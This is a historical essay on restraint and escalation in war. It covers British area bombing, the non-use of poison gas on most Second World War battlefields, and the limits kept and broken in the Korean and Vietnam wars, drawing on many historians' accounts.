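Much of this followed from the limits on what crews could hit. In April 1940 the RAF had decided to bomb mainly at night, when German fighters were less dangerous. But it had poor navigation equipment, and crews often could not find a factory in the dark. For months their commanders believed that they could. In the autumn of 1940, intelligence reports suggested that bombing had affected a quarter of Germany's productive capacity. That December the RAF attacked the centre of Mannheim in retaliation for a German raid on Coventry, and most crews reported leaving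 it in flames. Daylight reconnaissance photographs then showed that the bombs had scattered widely, many of them outside the target area. Photographs of two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, taken after two large attacks, showed no major damage to either.

In January 1941 the Chiefs of Staff recommended concentrating on oil plants anyway. Churchill wanted more ruthless retaliation against German cities, but the Cabinet approved the oil plan. But crews could attack another target when weather or darkness hid a refinery, and much of the time they did. The other target was often an "industrial area".

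For the Butt Report of 1941, the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt checked crews' claims against photographs taken from their aircraft during the raids. He found that only 20 per cent of aircraft had dropped their bombs within five miles of the target, according to History Hit. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly eighty square miles, so a bomb counted as close could still have landed in open country. Among the crews who believed they had attacked their target, about one in three had come within five miles. Over the Ruhr, where industrial haze made targets harder to see, only about one in ten had.

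A force that inaccurate could bomb cities, switch to daylight raids or stop. Noble Frankland, one of the official historians of the British campaign, thought the only practical way to continue a strategic offensive was area bombing, which means bombing a built-up district as a whole. His argument explains why the RAF couldn't keep to oil plants, but not why Britain went on bombing. In *Area bombing*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Richard Overy points to Britain's defeats. By early 1942 the British had lost Greece, Crete and Singapore and were in trouble in Egypt, and bombing was something they could still do to Germany. Overy calls this "a moral expediency".

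Many senior airmen had also wanted to attack morale even before the evidence forced them to give up on precision. Hugh Trenchard, who had led the RAF in the 1920s, argued before the war that workers' morale was a legitimate target. In July 1940 Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, objected to a short list of aircraft factories and oil plants. He preferred targets spread over a wider area, partly because the raids would alarm more people. Richard Peirse, the vice-chief of the Air Staff, saw damage to civilian life as acceptable only as a by-product of attacks on military targets. That autumn Portal became Chief of the Air Staff and Peirse took over Bomber Command, and each began to move towards the other's view. For these two, at least, the preference seems to have depended partly on the job, since a commander needed targets his crews could reach and the Air Staff had to defend a strategy.

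The area bombing directive of February 1942 removed most of the remaining ambiguity inside the RAF about its targets. The next day Portal, worried that someone might misunderstand it, wrote that the aiming points were to be "the built-up areas, and not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". In November he set out a plan to destroy six million German homes and kill 900,000 people by the end of 1944.

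The fire raids put this policy into practice. British and American researchers had spent two years testing which mix of bombs would best burn German buildings. On the night of 27 July 1943, 729 British aircraft dropped about 1,200 tons of incendiaries on working-class districts of Hamburg in little more than an hour. The fires merged into a single firestorm that sucked the oxygen out of the surrounding streets and cellars. Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira gives a death toll of 40,000 to 50,000 for the whole series of raids. Dry, warm weather helped the fire spread, but the result was hardly an accident, because planners had rated the city's vulnerability to fire as "outstanding".

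American commanders preferred to bomb specific targets by day. By 1943, though, their crews were often bombing German cities through cloud, and in 1945 they turned to fire raids on Japan. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned about sixteen square miles of Tokyo and killed perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people. Japan had bombed Chongqing and other Chinese cities, but it could not do the same to American cities. Any restraint that fear of retaliation had once imposed in Europe was therefore absent from the American bombing of Japan.

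### Who escalated first

Whether Germany or Britain first broke the restraint on bombing cities depends on which act counts. Germany was the first to bomb a large city heavily in the European war, at Warsaw. In May 1940 Britain became the first to bomb industry deep inside the other's territory, and it was later the first to bomb the other's capital deliberately. Germany began the first sustained campaign against a capital in September 1940. Britain was the first to state, though only in secret orders, that civilian morale was the aim of its main bombing campaign.

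German orders give some support to the view that Britain led the way in bombing cities. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* reports that in May 1940 the Luftwaffe had strict instructions not to bomb residential and industrial areas without pressing reasons. Germany wanted to avoid British retaliation against the Ruhr and to capture factories intact. These limits were real, even though the motives were selfish. But Jodl's memorandum shows that German leaders were ready to attack civilians once it seemed useful, and in his order of 1 August Hitler reserved the decision for himself. Sallagar noticed that nearly all the German histories he consulted left out the accidental bombing of London on 24 August, which makes the British raid on Berlin look unprovoked.

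The British record is no more flattering, although ministers had real scruples about killing civilians and kept their promise through the winter of 1939. Airmen regarded the promise as temporary, and the government relaxed it when France was collapsing. Sallagar stresses Hitler's choices and treats Britain as drifting. I think "drift" fits 1940 and much of 1941 better than it fits Portal's plans of 1942.

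### Why there was no unmistakable breach

Warsaw and Rotterdam were defended towns close to the ground fighting, where even the draft rules of 1923 allowed some bombing. The Germans bombed London by mistake in August 1940, but the British could not know that. The RAF's raids on Berlin were small and did little damage. Hitler initially told the Luftwaffe to aim at London's docks and public utilities, but at night, aiming at these rather than the houses around them made almost no practical difference.

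British targets also changed gradually. Refineries became acceptable targets because armies need fuel, followed by other factories and then the towns in which factories stood. A draft of the October 1940 directive described the objectives in these towns as "military", but somebody crossed the word out. Sallagar argues that keeping to the existing limits would have required a decision to halt the offensive, whereas exceeding them often required no new decision. The Cabinet had debated for days before the first Ruhr raids, but by February 1942 it was largely approving what crews already did.

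The limit also depended on what an airman was trying to hit, which people on the ground could not tell. A bomb that missed a factory by two miles destroyed the same houses as a bomb aimed at them. British statements remained ambiguous about the intended targets even after the orders no longer were. In October 1943 Arthur Harris, by then head of Bomber Command, asked the Air Ministry to say openly that the campaign aimed to destroy cities and kill German workers, but the ministry refused.

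## Why gas stayed off most battlefields, 1925–1945

In 1939 gas looked no easier to restrain than bombing. The Hague Declaration of 1899 had already banned projectiles made to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened about 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry 168 tons of chlorine to the Allied trenches, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I*. Germany claimed this was legal because cylinders were not projectiles. Britain's prime minister privately admitted to the king that this was perhaps literally true, as Ulf Schmidt reports in his chapter of Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017). Five months later the British used gas at Loos, where the wind changed and blew it back over hundreds of their own men.

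Chlorine and the more poisonous phosgene attacked the lungs, and a good mask stopped them. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, was an oily liquid that burned skin and eyes and stayed dangerous on the ground for days, so a mask alone was not enough. By 1918 more than a quarter of German shells contained chemicals. Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* puts gas casualties in the First World War at about 1.29 million, of whom roughly 93 per cent survived. Gas had not decided the war, but many soldiers and scientists expected it to be used again. Fritz Haber, the chemist behind Germany's gas programme, said in 1919 that no army could ignore it in future.

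Governments prepared for gas warfare. Britain had reportedly stored more than five million respirators by 1937, and in October 1939 the War Cabinet increased production of phosgene and mustard gas, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*. British policy allowed gas only in retaliation, but in April 1940 the army and air staffs were already wondering whether that policy would last once "the gloves are really off".

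### Plans and warnings, 1940–1943

In 1940 Churchill considered using gas to slow a German landing in southern England, as the historian Richard Overy notes in EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy. Using gas first would have broken Britain's promise under the Geneva Protocol. Yet that September Churchill told the Chiefs of Staff that Britain "should never begin, but we must be able to reply". He ordered them to study retaliation against German civilians on the largest possible scale, which led to the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). Germany never invaded, so Churchill never had to choose between keeping the promise and using gas to defend the beaches.

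The Allies then made their threats public. In May 1942 Churchill warned Hitler that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. On 5 June Roosevelt told Japan that the United States would treat gas attacks on China as attacks on itself (Roosevelt 1942, *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). In April 1943, after hearing a rumour from Spain that Germany was planning to use gas on the Soviet front, Churchill offered Stalin a renewed British warning in a telegram (Churchill Archives Centre 1943). Roosevelt at first saw "no useful purpose" in adding his own statement (Dunn 1943, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*).

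By 8 June Roosevelt had changed his mind. He promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" for gas attacks on any Allied country, and named munition centres and seaports throughout the attacker's territory as targets (Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*, a newspaper report). Berlin radio denied any plan to use gas and accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of preparing an alibi for using it themselves (Papers Past's *German Repudiation*). Roosevelt's accompanying promise not to use gas first mattered as much as the threat, because German leaders would have gained nothing by holding back if they had expected Allied gas attacks whatever they did.

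### Bari, Normandy and Churchill's minute

Threatening to retaliate with gas required keeping it within reach of the front. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari damaged an Allied ship carrying mustard gas, releasing the gas. The Allies tried hard to hide the release. One danger was that an enemy who discovered gas stocks might assume an attack was coming and strike first, a risk Dorsey discusses more generally. Unlike the accidental bombing of London in 1940, Bari did not set off a series of reprisals. The gas was the Allies' own, so neither side had an enemy gas attack to retaliate for.

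The Normandy landings of June 1944 may have been Germany's best opportunity to use gas. *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*, a 1985 American Heritage article by the historian Barton Bernstein, reports that an American chemical warfare expert concluded after the war that gas could have delayed the invasion by six months. The British took the danger seriously. When Churchill proposed cutting the staff who made gas, the Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised waiting until after the assault, and he agreed.

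British military chiefs also worried about white phosphorus, a burning chemical that General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, intended to use. Officials considered it lawful for making smoke or starting fires but possibly unlawful against people, and they feared Germany might respond with gas. Eisenhower refused to give it up. The question reached Churchill only on 21 June, after the early assault, and he apparently did not pursue it.

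About a week after the Normandy landings, Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at Britain, and they killed 2,700 people. On 6 July Churchill asked his military advisers for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" so thoroughly that most of the population would need constant medical care, but only if gas was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed moral objections and compared shifting views of what was forbidden to fashions in women's skirts. In the previous war, he pointed out, everyone had used gas and regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden, and now everyone bombed cities.

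Churchill's advisers answered on 26 July that gas would divert aircraft from more effective bombing and would not be decisive. They thought Germany would probably retaliate against England with devastating effect, and perhaps elsewhere in Europe and against Allied prisoners. Churchill was "not at all convinced", but he gave way. He complained that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", but the advisers' report left out moral considerations altogether, according to Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013).

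Lewis, a British politician, credits mutual deterrence alone for keeping gas off the battlefield. The advisers' answer only partly supports him, because they also thought ordinary bombs were a better use of aircraft. They thought anthrax was more promising and might have a major effect on the war, but Britain depended on American supplies and would not have had enough until well into 1945.

### What German leaders believed

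Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked and did not know about. I.G. Farben had developed tabun, which could kill within minutes, and Germany also had sarin. The US Army's medical textbook on chemical weapons, quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), describes the likely effect of German attacks with these agents as "devastating".

The best-known account of why Germany held back comes from Otto Ambros, an I.G. Farben chemist who directed the government's committee on chemical weapons. He briefed Hitler on 15 May 1943. According to his testimony in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, he reported that Germany had met less than half of the General Staff's requirements for most types of gas. Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for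 mustard gas, could probably make more of the gas than Germany could. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, since scientists had described it in print as early as 1902 and sarin appeared in patents, and that other countries could soon make both in much larger quantities.

Ambros was right about quantity, though wrong about nerve agents. The United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, against about 70,000 for Germany and 40,000 for Britain. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports a claim by the chemist Frank Dinan that Ambros exaggerated what the Allies could do. But Ambros may simply have been mistaken. Histclo's *World War II air campaign*, an amateur history that draws here on a book by Tucker, says German intelligence believed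 the Americans and Soviets had similar weapons.

Ambros was on trial when he gave this account, and had every reason to say he had discouraged gas warfare. As HistoryNet describes them, the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister who brought him to the meeting, broadly agree with his account, but Speer also had a reputation to protect. Ambros also testified that the advocates of gas tried again in August 1944, and that he and Speer resisted them. In a part of the transcript reproduced by PHDN, a website on Holocaust history, he named the Nazi leaders Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann as the people in favour. If he was truthful, the Allied threat worked partly because German leaders believed in an Allied weapon that did not exist.

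Germany had other reasons for restraint earlier in the war. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of its newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began, and that early victories and shortages of raw materials then made gas a lower priority. Gas was also poorly suited to a fast advance. *Poison Gas in War*, a wartime article in The New Republic, argued that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans by contaminating ground they had to cross. These reasons explain German restraint in 1940 and 1941 much better than in 1944, when Germany was retreating and might have welcomed contaminated ground behind it.

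During these years, the German state murdered millions of people with gas, most of them Jews. The victims were captives, not an armed enemy, so the murders do not count as a breach of the battlefield restraint. But they make it very unlikely that moral distaste kept Hitler from using gas against the Allied armies. Some writers point instead to his own gassing in 1918. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence for that. A small group in the United States urged Roosevelt to threaten to use gas against Germany unless the murders stopped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that this was outside their responsibilities.

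### American proposals against Japan

In November 1943 the United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days capturing Tarawa, a small Pacific atoll. Major General William Porter, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, then asked his superiors to start using gas. He argued that American control of the air made Japanese reprisals impossible. Some newspapers agreed, but about three-quarters of Americans opposed using gas first.

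The army's Operations Division turned Porter down because using gas in the Pacific might lead Germany to use it in Europe, where the Allies were preparing to land in France. The navy and the air forces were unenthusiastic for their own reasons. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, thought no available gas matched high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound".

After heavy losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa before the American landing there. He later said the main obstacle had been opposition from Britain, which feared that Germany might use gas in its last weeks. Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that danger. On 29 May Marshall proposed using gas, perhaps mustard gas, against the remaining pockets of Japanese resistance to "drench them and sicken them". Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American forces in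 the Pacific, saw no reason not to use gas, of any kind, against Japan itself.

In June Marshall's planners set out the case for using gas against Japan. Japan had produced only 7,500 tons of chemical agents, an eighteenth of the American total, and could not use gas from the air against American troops outside its main islands. It might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but only "to a limited extent". Public support for using gas had risen to nearly 40 per cent, and the planners thought an education programme would overcome the remaining prejudice.

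Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, objected, reminding Marshall on 20 June that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out using gas first. Roosevelt had died in April, but nobody had withdrawn his pledge. Marshall apparently never took the proposal to President Truman. Bernstein notes that Marshall called gas useful but never argued it was necessary. In August the atomic bombs and Japan's surrender made the question moot. Bernstein thinks Truman might have given way if the fighting had continued into the winter.

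### Ethiopia and China

Italy used gas during its conquest of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Witnesses and newspapers accused it of dropping mustard gas bombs on civilians and hospital patients as well as troops, and at first it vehemently denied using gas. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol without reserving the right to retaliate, so its formal promise was stricter than Britain's or France's, but Ethiopia had no gas of its own to use in response.

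Japan used gas in China from July 1937, within weeks of the start of full-scale war. Walter Grunden, in another chapter of Friedrich and colleagues' book, reports allegations of up to 2,091 uses and estimates of between 36,968 and 80,000 casualties, though he warns that the documentation is poor. Japanese troops mostly used tear gas or smoke that caused sneezing and vomiting, but later they also used lethal gases. At Ichang in October 1941, they fired gas shells for more than four hours and dropped over 300 gas bombs. An American officer who investigated confirmed the use of mustard gas and counted 1,600 casualties, including 600 dead.

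After the war, Japanese generals tried to blur what counted as poison gas. General Hata Shunroku, who had commanded in China, told American interrogators that his troops could use tear and sneezing gas "at any time", and that neither was a poison gas. Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, pointed out that police forces used tear gas worldwide, and insisted he had forbidden anything more harmful. Grunden concludes that Tojo, Hata and a third general were plainly lying on many points.

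Roosevelt's warning of June 1942 did not protect China. Japan used the more harmful gases there more often in 1942 and 1943. The United States did not retaliate, and it did not yet have enough gas in the Pacific to do so on a large scale. According to Bernstein, Roosevelt and his advisers correctly saw the attacks as decisions by local commanders rather than a new Japanese policy. That looks too generous to Japan's leaders. By Hata's account, Imperial General Headquarters had given troops general permission to use the milder gases, and *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a book extract on the blog Far Outliers, says Emperor Hirohito approved the use of gas in southern China in July 1940.

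Japan was far more restrained against enemies who had gas of their own. The army's chief of staff explicitly prohibited gas when the army moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941. In the Pacific, Japanese forces were to use gas only if the Allies used it first. Grunden mentions two breaches, both on Guadalcanal in January 1943, when soldiers used toxic smoke against American troops. In the summer of 1944 the army withdrew its gas munitions from the field so that a desperate unit could not provoke retaliation by using them. American investigators found that, to avoid a general gas war, Japan had even been prepared to overlook small, local uses of gas by the Allies.

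### Fear of retaliation and its rivals

Fear of retaliation explains this pattern well. The Ethiopians and Chinese suffered large-scale gas attacks and could not retaliate in kind, while the major powers that could did not start using gas against one another. Japan is the strongest example because the same army, in the same years, treated enemies that could retaliate differently from those that could not. The comparison is imperfect because the Japanese were often attacking across open country in China, whereas on the Pacific islands they were defending cramped positions where gas was hard to use. But the army also banned gas in Indochina, where it was advancing.

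The low military value of gas is hard to separate from deterrence as an explanation for restraint. Gas worked very well against troops without masks and training, but badly against troops who had them. Hata said that Chinese soldiers would "break and run" as soon as his men used sneezing gas. Enemies with good protection generally had gas too, so both explanations predict restraint against them. If German gas could really have delayed the Normandy invasion by six months, low value cannot explain why Germany didn't use it. But that estimate came from a specialist in chemical warfare, who may have overestimated what gas could do.

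Historians disagree about how much lack of preparation explains the restraint. Edward Spiers considers it a principal reason, while Schmidt doubts that it would have stopped the Allies if they had badly needed gas. The American gas service received $1 billion in 1942, after years on budgets of about $1.5 million, yet John Ellis van Courtland Moon finds that the United States was never ready for gas warfare in the Pacific. Restraint probably caused some of this unreadiness, since commanders had little reason to tie up scarce shipping moving gas munitions forward when they did not expect to use them.

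Leaders' personal distaste for gas mattered mainly in Washington. Bernstein argues that Roosevelt's known opposition discouraged planners from seriously considering first use, and so kept them from pressing him to change his mind. Leahy told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare would violate "every Christian ethic" he had ever heard of. Churchill felt no such distaste, and it is implausible that Hitler did.

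A stigma can restrain leaders who do not share it, because they still have to consider what others will think. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, accepts that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, but argues that neither deterrence nor the low usefulness of gas fully explains the restraint. He quotes the American general Alden Waitt, who called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese cave defences. In 1945, while the United States was burning Japanese cities and preparing to use the atomic bomb, its planners behaved as though the stigma against gas was real. They wanted to re-educate the public, and one army report warned against staging a fake Japanese gas attack as a pretext because the truth would probably come out.

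American restraint towards Japan is the strongest evidence against deterrence as the explanation for why gas was not used. The United States had eighteen times Japan's gas production, control of the air and senior generals who wanted to use gas, yet it did not use it. Defenders of deterrence can reply that the United States had to consider German retaliation until May 1945. The documents support this, since the army gave that reason when it turned Porter down, and Marshall remembered it as the main obstacle before Okinawa. Defenders can add that Japan could still have gassed Chinese civilians after Germany surrendered, but this argument is much weaker because American planners considered that risk and recommended gas anyway.

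Fear of retaliation therefore explains little about the last three months of the war. Leahy's objection, Roosevelt's pledge, the stigma attached to gas, and the competing plans of the navy and air forces all worked against using it, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Those three months were also a short test of restraint, because the war ended before the invasion of Japan's main islands planned for November, where Marshall most wanted to use gas.

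Overy raises a further difficulty for deterrence as an explanation, which is that the threat of retaliation with ordinary bombs did not stop Britain or Germany from bombing each other's cities. The difference may lie partly in how each limit could be crossed. The RAF came to bomb city centres by small steps. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, describe "no gas" as a simple limit that both sides could understand. The limit was not perfectly clear, as the worry over phosphorus shows, and Japan went from tear gas to mustard gas in China. But in Europe and the Pacific, using gas first required a deliberate decision, which gave other people a chance to object.

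Churchill had to ask his advisers for a plan, and they told him that using gas would not be worthwhile. Marshall needed the president's approval to use gas, and probably the Allies' agreement. Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* calls American gas policy "a captive of coalition policy" for this reason. Admiral Hart, by contrast, had consulted nobody before he ordered unrestricted submarine warfare.

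## Limits on escalation in the Korean and Vietnam wars

Roosevelt had announced that the United States would not use gas first, but most of the limits that held in Korea and Vietnam rested on neither a treaty nor an exchange of promises. Each side had to work out what the other would tolerate, largely by watching how it behaved.

### The Yalu border

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. In August the United States answered a charge that its aircraft had strafed Manchuria, the region of China across the Yalu river from North Korea. It told the UN Security Council (1950) that its pilots had strict instructions not to cross the frontier, and that it would welcome an investigation on the spot.

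Chinese soldiers began secretly crossing the Yalu in mid-October, three days after China's foreign ministry issued a blunt public warning, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*. Manchuria was now a sanctuary, meaning territory that one side leaves alone even though it serves the enemy. On 6 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent new orders to General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander. In their telegram, held in State Department records, they told him to take "extreme care" not to violate Manchurian territory or airspace. They also withheld permission to bomb dams and power plants on the river, explaining that it was vital "to localize the fighting".

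Later that month Washington considered letting pilots chase attacking aircraft back over the border, an exception called hot pursuit. U. Alexis Johnson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a French diplomat asking whether the Americans were consulting France or merely informing it. The allies objected and Washington dropped the idea, although some American pilots chased enemy fighters across the river anyway.

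The communist side also limited its attacks. Apart from small night raids, its aircraft generally left alone the port of Pusan, the crowded UN airfields in South Korea, the ships offshore and the American bases in Japan. This was partly because American bombers kept wrecking the North Korean airfields from which communist fighters could have reached further south. But China also risked retaliation. In 1951 American officials told their allies that the United States had to be free to decide whether an attack on its forces called for immediate counter-action, and Manchuria was the obvious target. It is hard to say how much of the communist restraint was choice.

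### The Soviet pilots

Soviet airmen fought Americans over Korea for two years (Arbitter, 2020, in *Book Review*, discussing Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*). The Soviet Union disguised their aircraft as Chinese or North Korean and kept them away from places where the Americans might capture a pilot. American intelligence found out anyway, but the US government kept the secret. In the early 1990s, Soviet archives and interviews with former pilots revealed the pilots' role. Washington declassified American intelligence documents about half a century after the events, according to Lawfare, and these showed that US officials had known and kept quiet.

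Carson, a political scientist, thinks both governments feared that the war would escalate against their wishes. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, he argues that a government that intervenes secretly hides its role from people at home who might demand more, and that its enemy can read the secrecy as a sign that it means to limit its involvement. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have had to publicly refuse calls to attack Soviet bases. Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) treats secrecy as a way to create "sustainable limits in war".

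Carson's explanation is persuasive, though American officials probably also wanted to protect the intelligence sources that had revealed the pilots. If it is right, the limit survived a serious breach because the breach was visible to the two governments but not to their publics.

### MacArthur and the atomic bomb

MacArthur and Truman's administration had both underestimated the danger that China would intervene in Korea. MacArthur then publicly challenged Truman's decision not to bomb China, according to *To Hanoi and Back*, an official US Air Force history (Thompson 2000). Truman dismissed him in April 1951. MacArthur was a popular hero, and dismissing him hurt Truman badly, but the Joint Chiefs supported the dismissal. Had they sided with MacArthur, Truman would have found the limit on bombing China much harder to defend.

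Truman alarmed his allies in November 1950 by saying that the use of the atomic bomb in Korea was under active consideration, and the British prime minister flew to Washington. The United States never used it there. As with gas, there were several reasons for restraint. Allies opposed using the bomb, it risked war with the Soviet Union, good targets were scarce, and the United States wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Europe. General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the American nuclear bomber force, complained in 1954 that "we have never raised the ante" in Korea and Indochina.

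The United States also ruled out using nuclear weapons in its bombing of North Vietnam. LeMay did not want to say so publicly, because he thought the threat was useful even if nobody intended to carry it out. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder* quotes General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, complaining of "an almost paranoid fear of nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union". The fear was more reasonable than Westmoreland suggested, because the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons by then than in 1950.

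### The destruction of North Korea's cities

The limit on bombing across the border protected Manchuria but not North Korean civilians. Truman allowed the bombing of North Korean cities from the early weeks of the war. After China intervened, MacArthur ordered his airmen to destroy the towns between the front and the Yalu, and by 1953 most of North Korea's cities were in ruins. In June 1952, the United States lifted its ban on bombing the power plants on the Yalu. Near the end of the war, American aircraft also bombed irrigation dams.

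The same government therefore kept one limit strictly while it abandoned another. North Korea could not retaliate against American cities, and bombing its towns evidently seemed much less likely to start a larger war than bombing China. Japan's use of gas followed the same pattern, in which the victims who could not hit back got the least protection.

### Signals between Washington and Beijing

In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against communist North Vietnam, which was supporting an insurgency in the South. President Lyndon Johnson had been a first-term senator when China entered the Korean War, and he was determined to avoid a repeat. He forbade an invasion of the North and the kind of city bombing that Truman had permitted in Korea.

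China sent its own warnings. On 2 April its premier, Zhou Enlai, met Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was expecting to visit Washington. Zhou later described the message he had given Khan, in the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965). It had four parts:

- China would not start a war with the United States.
- China meant what it said, and would go to Vietnam if Vietnam needed it, as it had gone to Korea.
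- China was ready for war.
- If the United States extended the war to Chinese territory, the war would "have no limits". The Americans could fight in the air, but China could fight on the ground.

Johnson postponed Khan's visit, so China repeated the warning through a British diplomat. The United States announced that it did not intend to invade North Vietnam or destroy its government. China sent more than 100,000 labourers and anti-aircraft troops to repair and defend North Vietnamese railways, but did not send an army to fight in the South. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* (2009) concludes that the two governments reached a tacit understanding, mainly through subtle public signals. Lin (2004), in *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, dates this understanding to mid-1965.

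Lin argues, against critics who think China was bluffing, that China would have intervened if the ground war had spread to the North. *Washington Deterred* argues nearly the opposite, that American caution was self-defeating and that China would probably have fought only if it thought it was defending itself. But it concedes a "substantial possibility" that energetic American action would have brought China into the war. China could easily have seen an American army advancing towards its border as a threat to itself, so the two views may support similar caution about an invasion. They differ more over the bombing, where Johnson probably had more room to escalate than he used.

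### How the White House approved targets

The White House drew zones on the map in which airmen could not attack freely.

| Area | Restricted zone | Prohibited zone inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, the capital | 30 nautical miles around the centre | 10 nautical miles |
| Haiphong, the main port | 10 nautical miles around the centre | 4 nautical miles |
| Chinese border | 25 to 30 nautical miles deep | None |

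Around the two cities, targets in either zone needed specific White House approval, which was harder to get for the prohibited zones. Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, traces how a target reached the president:

1. The Seventh Air Force and the navy's carrier force proposed it, and their superiors in Hawaii reviewed it.
2. The Joint Chiefs reviewed it again. They often left out targets that they did not expect the president to approve.
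3. Civilian staff under Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reassessed it and recommended restrictions on the attack.
4. The State Department checked that it would not interfere with peace initiatives.
5. At a Tuesday lunch, Johnson and a few advisers looked at a single sheet of paper on each target. It gave the military advantage, the risk to American aircrews, the expected civilian casualties and the danger to foreigners. Each person graded the target, they averaged the grades, and Johnson made the choice.

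Many people could reject a proposed target before it reached Johnson, but only he could approve it. He also set details such as the number of aircraft, the route and the permitted weapons. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended only about three of the lunches each quarter. At first, airmen had to hit a target within the week or ask for approval again, which was difficult because cloud covered the country for months at a time. Still, Johnson had approved more than 200 targets by the end of 1966.

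President Johnson considered more than a target's military value. On 28 June 1966 McNamara telephoned him for authority to bomb two large oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong that evening. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Johnson hesitated because of events planned for 30 June, including his trip to the Midwest, and asked what would happen if a bomb hit a Soviet tanker.

### What the airmen thought it cost

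By the time Johnson approved the oil strikes, North Vietnam had moved much of its fuel into drums scattered around the country. Airmen saw this as typical. Of 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, only about 1,000 went to the 22 fixed targets the White House had authorised. On most of the rest, pilots looked for trucks and other targets along roads and railways. One pilot told a senator that he resented risking his life in an expensive aircraft to bomb "an empty barracks or a bus".

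Military planners also thought that the civilians in Washington misunderstood targets. The planners wanted to bomb a North Vietnamese factory that made 11,000 tyres a year, because the 15,000 trucks that carried supplies depended on it. McNamara's staff pointed out that the factory made only thirty tyres a day, far fewer than any American manufacturer.

The rules on anti-aircraft missiles caused the most anger. The Americans first detected missile sites in North Vietnam in April 1965, but Johnson allowed attacks on them only after a missile had shot down an aircraft in July. Even then, pilots could attack only sites in the southern part of the country that were firing. The missiles had a range of seventeen nautical miles, so a battery inside Hanoi's ten-mile prohibited zone could fire at aircraft outside it without risk of being bombed. North Vietnam learned the rules and put missiles and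 guns in populated areas and on irrigation dikes.

Parks, a military lawyer, argues that most of these restrictions had little basis in the law of war. The law prohibited excessive civilian casualties, while the White House approved only targets where strikes were likely to cause very few. His further claim that the campaign would "undoubtedly" have ended well for the United States if Johnson had taken legal advice is much too confident. Before 1968 the communist forces in the South were mostly fighting a guerrilla war and needed few supplies from outside. Bad weather hampered flying for about half of each year, and the navy and air force ran largely separate campaigns. The rules probably did lead to more American deaths, but it does not follow that they caused the United States to lose the war.

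Even with limits, the bombing was destructive. DocsTeach's *Rolling Thunder 53 Strike Map* (1967) gives campaign totals of 643,000 tons of bombs and approximately 52,000 civilian deaths.

### The Lavelle affair

Rules can become stricter on their way down the chain of command. Parks reports that when the White House told airmen to avoid targets in populated areas, subordinate commanders turned this into a ban because they feared being blamed for any incident. Commanders could also undermine the rules, as Colonel Jacksel Broughton did in 1967 when he destroyed evidence that his pilots had strafed a Soviet ship.

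The best-documented evasion came after Johnson stopped bombing the North in 1968. Reconnaissance flights continued, and their fighter escorts could make "protective reaction" strikes on air defences. By 1971 the rules allowed attacks on any missile or gun site in the southern part of North Vietnam that "fires at or is activated against" American aircraft. A site counted as activated when its radar locked on to an aircraft, which set off a warning tone in the cockpit.

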